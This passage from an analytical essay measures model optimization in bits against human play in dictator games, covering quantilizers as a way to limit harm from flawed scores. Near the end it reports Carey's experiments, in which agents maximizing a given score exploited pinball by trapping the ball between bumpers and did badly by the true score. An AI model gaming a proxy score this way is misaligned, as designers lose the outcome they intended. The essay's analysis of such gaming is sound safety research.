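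GPT-4 gave $50 all thirty times, which a quantilizer that scores gifts by generosity would be unlikely to do. With q = 0.22, such an agent would give $100 about a quarter of the time (5.44/22), so the probability of thirty gifts in a row without one of $100 would be about one in 5,000. A smaller q would make $100 more common, and a larger one would add gifts below $50. If the score is closeness to an even split, however, a quantilizer gives $50 every time for any q up to 0.167, just as a maximizer would.

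#### Why the base is human

Taylor limited the agent to the top fraction of a base distribution because a score may leave out something its designers care about. An agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash if that were profitable and the score didn't count the damage. Such omissions can do the most harm when an agent takes rare, extreme actions, and a maximizer is free to pick those every time.

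A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the harm that the score leaves out is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of acting like the base distribution. The limit is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. The expected harm reaches this limit if all of the harmful actions are in the top fraction. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good one, but someone who optimizes hard for the wrong feature might pick the rotten one every time.

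*Embedded Agency* also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. Human actions are an attractive source because people rarely cause catastrophes by accident. This suggests that human actions are fairly safe, but it doesn't show that people optimize very little, so a distribution can be a good base for a quantilizer and still be a poor zero point for measuring optimization.

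MIRI calls quantilization a formal version of satisficing, but satisficers and quantilizers can behave differently. A satisficer that needs at least $40 may take the highest-paying option available, because that also meets its threshold. A quantilizer has to spread its choices over everything in the top fraction, so it can't always take a rare best option.

### Unusual tastes and difficult achievements

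In the table of conversions, a dictator who gives everything scores nearly three times as many bits as one who keeps everything. But the two choices are equally easy, since the player only has to type 100 or 0. Giving everything is rare because few people want to do it.

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the same point with two buttons. One brings about the best possible world by the agent's standards, and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first button scores far higher on Yudkowsky's measure, although the agent does equally little in both cases. The commenter concludes that a measure of optimization should also depend on how hard the result is to achieve from the agent's starting point.

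A default distribution can account for difficulty if it describes what would happen without the agent's effort. A taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in a city, so obtaining one in a desert counts as more bits of optimization. But human choices in a dictator game reflect what people want, so a rare choice is evidence of an unusual goal and little evidence of how strongly the player pursues it.

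The mixture of goals also makes scores hard to compare. Complete selfishness scores 1.5 bits and complete generosity scores 4.2, but each player is at the top of their own ranking, so the gap doesn't show that the generous player is a stronger optimizer. If most people became completely generous, the generous player would score close to zero and the selfish one would score many bits, even though both played exactly as before.

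### The ceiling

No choice can score more bits than

log₂(1 / share of people who make the best choice),

so a game in which many people already make the best choice can't reveal a strong optimizer. A perfect selfish maximizer gets 1.47 bits as dictator, and so does a person who keeps the money without thinking about it.

The ceiling depends on the experiment. In the study by Cherry and colleagues, fewer than 20% of dictators kept everything when the money was unearned, so that choice scored more than 2.3 bits. When dictators had earned the money and chose anonymously, about 95% kept everything, and the same choice scored 0.07 bits. Keeping everything maximized the dictator's money in both conditions, so the score fell only because more people did it.

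Breaking ties at random helps with part of this. If the 36% who give nothing are placed at random within the top 36% of the ranking, the average person again scores exactly 1.44 bits, and a model that always keeps everything averages 2.91. The difference, 1.47 bits, is a fair measure of how far the model departs from the play of a randomly chosen person. It can't exceed 1.47 bits however capable the model is, so a researcher should report the highest possible score next to the model's own. Otherwise, readers could mistake the best result the game allows for a weak one.

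Another weakness is that the measure uses only the order of the outcomes. A result slightly better than most people's counts as much as a far better one if equally few people match it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the sizes of the differences by measuring the share of the default expected utility, above the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With Engel's averages, keeping everything would score about 0.99 bits, because the people who keep $100 account for about half of all the money that dictators keep. If the rules also let dictators throw away $100 of their own and nobody did, the score would rise to 1.25 bits. An option that no one uses shouldn't change the score, and the post rejects this version because it depends too much on the worst outcome.

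### People are already optimizing

A zero on this scale doesn't mean that a player isn't optimizing. It means that everyone in the reference distribution does at least as well. To see how much this leaves out, compare the human reference with a player who picks a whole-dollar gift from $0 to $100 at random. That player keeps everything once in 101 games, so keeping everything is worth 6.66 bits against random choice. For any choice at the top of its ranking, with no other choice tied with it,

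bits against random choice = bits against people + log₂(human share / random share).

For keeping everything, this is 6.66 = 1.47 + 5.19. Using the human reference removes 5.19 of the 6.66 bits because people keep everything 36 times as often as a random player would.

It would be wrong to call all of those 5.19 bits human optimization, because some people may keep everything out of habit or because zero is the first number they think of. The formula measures only how concentrated people's choices are on the top option, and that concentration can have the same variety of causes as a model's.

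For some purposes, a researcher wants to measure only how far a model goes beyond people. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even one that a chimpanzee would struggle to find, because they presume a base level of intelligence and judge how far a solution goes beyond it. Comparing a model with the human distribution makes that habit explicit. If the question is whether a model would go further than a person in pursuit of money, then doing what most people do should count for little. But Yudkowsky warns against treating impressiveness to humans as the basic quantity, because it depends on many facts about how people think.

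### Thirty choices by one model

Adding up the bits from repeated runs is not a sound way around the ceiling, because it can greatly overstate optimization. About 20.6% of MobLab dictators give $50, so each of GPT-4's gifts is worth 2.28 bits by closeness to an even split. Thirty of them add up to 68 bits, even though the model might simply be following the rule "go halves".

The sum is correct for one question only, which is how likely thirty randomly chosen people are to all give $50. GPT-4's thirty answers come from a single player. If one person in five always gives half, then a fifth of the population would also produce thirty identical gifts, and the whole series is worth the same 2.28 bits as a single gift. The answer depends on how often people repeat themselves:

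| Assumption about people who give $50 once | Bits for thirty $50 gifts |
|---|---|
| They always give $50 again | 2.3 |
| They give $50 again with a 90% chance each time | 6.7 |
| They are no more likely than anyone else to give $50 again | 68 |

The 90% is only an illustration, but it shows how far even fairly stable human choices would reduce the total.

Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers put in their effort once, while the program has to find good moves in every game. If chat tuning gave GPT-4 a tendency to split evenly, the thirty gifts may likewise reflect one event in training and no further search. Yudkowsky's post doesn't turn this distinction into a formula, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether GPT-4 ran a new search for each gift.

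Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes separately in each of five rounds with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10⁵ (100,000) times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so a limit on harm that is reassuring for a single action becomes almost worthless over the five rounds.

A better way to use repeated choices is to compare the model's whole series with series from individual people. Each person would play the same set of games, the researcher would combine each person's results into one score using a rule fixed in advance, and the model would be scored the same way and get a single place in the ranking. The 1,734 people who played at least five roles in the later MobLab selection would be a start. Even a model that did better than all of them would get a measured score of only about 10 or 11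 bits, far below 68.

### Rare results as evidence

Whether a result is evidence of an optimizer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the exact result if the player is an optimizer, divided by its probability if the player is not. A 10-bit result has a chance of only 1 in 1,024 under the reference distribution, but if every optimizer would reach at least 100 bits, it is evidence against an optimizer. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that concluding the player is probably an optimizer from the low chance alone repeats a common fallacy about p-values.

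The commenter adds that the original reasoning can work if an optimizer is equally likely to reach any number of bits. This is easy to check. In a task without ties, the probability density of b bits for a random person is (ln 2) × 2^(−b). For an optimizer that is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and B bits, it is 1/B. The likelihood ratio is then

2^b / (B × ln 2).

Each extra bit still doubles the evidence, but from a lower starting point. With B = 20, a 10-bit result favours the optimizer by about 74 to 1 rather than 1,024 to 1, and any result under 3.8 bits favours the random person. Most scores in the first table are below 3.8 bits, but the ceilings in those games would have prevented any optimizer from scoring much higher.

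The two approaches agree at the top of a ranking. A maximizer of closeness to an even split always gives $50, while a MobLab player gives $50 with a probability of 20.6%. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.206, or 4.9, and its logarithm is the same 2.28 bits. The approaches disagree just below the top. A dictator who gives away $1 out of $100 scores nearly as many bits by own payoff as one who keeps everything, but an exact maximizer of own payoff would never give the dollar, so the likelihood ratio is zero. A researcher who wants to allow for small mistakes has to specify how likely they are, for example with a choice precision λ.

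The likelihood ratio also depends on what the optimizer is compared with, which matters more for GPT-4's gifts. One $50 gift favours a maximizer of equality over a random person by 4.9 to 1. If the comparison is instead with a player who follows the rule "go halves", the ratio is exactly 1 however many gifts we observe, because both always give $50. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction with a coin that always comes up heads. Saying that the coin wants to come up heads is unnecessary, because "it always comes up heads" predicts its behaviour just as well. He thinks describing a system in terms of goals becomes useful when we can disturb it and still predict where it will end up, even though we can't predict the steps in between.

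#### Paying for the choice of score

A score devised after seeing the choice can make any choice look optimal, and bits give a rough way to correct for this. Yudkowsky proposes subtracting the evidence used to work out what the supposed mind wants and how powerful it is. Only the remainder can support the claim that there is an optimizer. If someone sees a random series of thirty coin flips and then says some mind wanted exactly that series, describing the goal uses up all 30 bits of apparent optimization.

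If a researcher tries k scores and reports the best result, a random person's chance of reaching b bits on at least one of them is at most k × 2^(−b). Subtracting log₂ k bits is therefore a safe correction. An even split that scores 2.58 bits by Engel's shares drops to 1.00 bit if the researcher also tried own payoff and partner payoff as scores, so that k = 3.

Even that is an overestimate in the dictator game. In Engel's data, 58.3% of dictators give nothing, half or everything, and each of these choices is the best possible by one of the three scores. Most dictators would therefore count as perfect maximizers of something simple, and being perfect on at least one of the three scores is worth only 0.78 bits.

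Correct predictions in other games can restore some of the lost evidence, but they can also fail, as they would for Gemini 1.5 Pro. As proposer in the ultimatum game, it often offered $90 to $99 out of $100, which few people do, so its offers would score highly on a measure of the partner's payoff. However, Xie and colleagues found that it often split the money evenly as dictator, so the high score did not identify a goal that also explained its choices in that game.

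### The case for people as the yardstick

Despite these problems, human choices have advantages over the alternatives, the first being that they are data. The measures in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* require a default distribution, and a commenter under the post argues that finding the right one is practically the whole problem. The MobLab players' choices don't settle which default is right, but they provide one that other researchers can check.

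The result is also easy to explain. A reader who has never heard of optimization power can understand "one person in twenty does at least as well", but not a utility error of 0.03 or a λ of 600, whose value changes with the unit of money.

A large sample lets us measure small shares precisely. With 10,335 dictators, the standard error on a share of 20% is about 0.4 percentage points, or 0.03 bits. With 30 people, it would be 7 points, or about half a bit. Sample size also limits the optimization strength we can measure. If a model does better than all 10,335 people, the true share who would match it is probably below 3 in 10,335. That puts the model's score at 11.7 bits or more, but the data can't distinguish a score of 12 from one of 40.

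Using uniform random choice as the reference requires no human data, but the measure then depends on how the researcher divides up the options. Keeping everything measures 6.66 bits if gifts are in whole dollars and 3.46 bits if they are in steps of $10. Human choices also depend on the steps, but usually much less, since most people who want to keep everything can do so on either scale. A base model would be a better reference for measuring what chat tuning added. However, it would not measure how far the tuned model exceeds human behaviour, and a base model that chooses almost at random would make its tuned version look like a strong optimizer.

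The choice of reference population remains the weakest part of the case, as it is for percentiles. A model's bits can be calculated relative to American students or to Machiguenga farmers, and both results are correct answers to different questions.

### Tasks that would suit the measure better

Most of the difficulties come from the games, not the formula. A better task would have a known objective, so that a rare result would reflect skill more than unusual taste. It would also have many options, and few people would find the best ones.

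Carey's experiments with quantilizers come closer to this. He used human demonstrations of three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley (901 demonstrations), making a one-legged robot hop (3,835) and playing video pinball (380). Each demonstration was a long series of actions with a score at the end, so an exact tie at the top was much less likely than in a dictator game. By the same calculation as for the dictators, the optimization strength of a system that beat all 380 pinball demonstrations would be at least 7 bits.

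The experiments also show that such a number would leave out whether an agent did what its designer wanted. In pinball, for example, an agent can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which Carey treated as cheating. Agents trained only to maximize the given score did well by that score in all three tasks, so they would count as strong optimizers, but they did badly by the true score, the one Carey cared about. The quantilizers did better than these agents by the true score. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

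An economic task could have the same features. Suppose a player divides 100 points among ten projects, each with its own formula for diminishing returns, and is told to make the total return as large as possible. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide the points, so choosing the best one would represent 42 bits of optimization relative to random choice. People paid according to their results would all have a reason to pursue that goal, but most would probably settle for a good division rather than the best one. If the formulas changed every round, so would the best division, and a model that always gave each project ten points would soon fall behind.

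This task would measure how well a model pursues an objective stated in the prompt. It wouldn't show which objective the model pursues when the prompt states none, which is the question that makes the dictator game interesting. To test that, the researcher could run the same task without telling the model to maximize anything and fix a few candidate scores beforehand, such as the total return, the return of the worst project and the evenness of the division. If there were four scores and the model reached 11 bits on one, 9 would remain after correcting for trying four. Nine bits would be very hard to explain as an ordinary human choice, unlike the 2.28 bits for an even split. Repeating the task with new formulas would show whether the model kept finding the best division or had only been lucky with the first.
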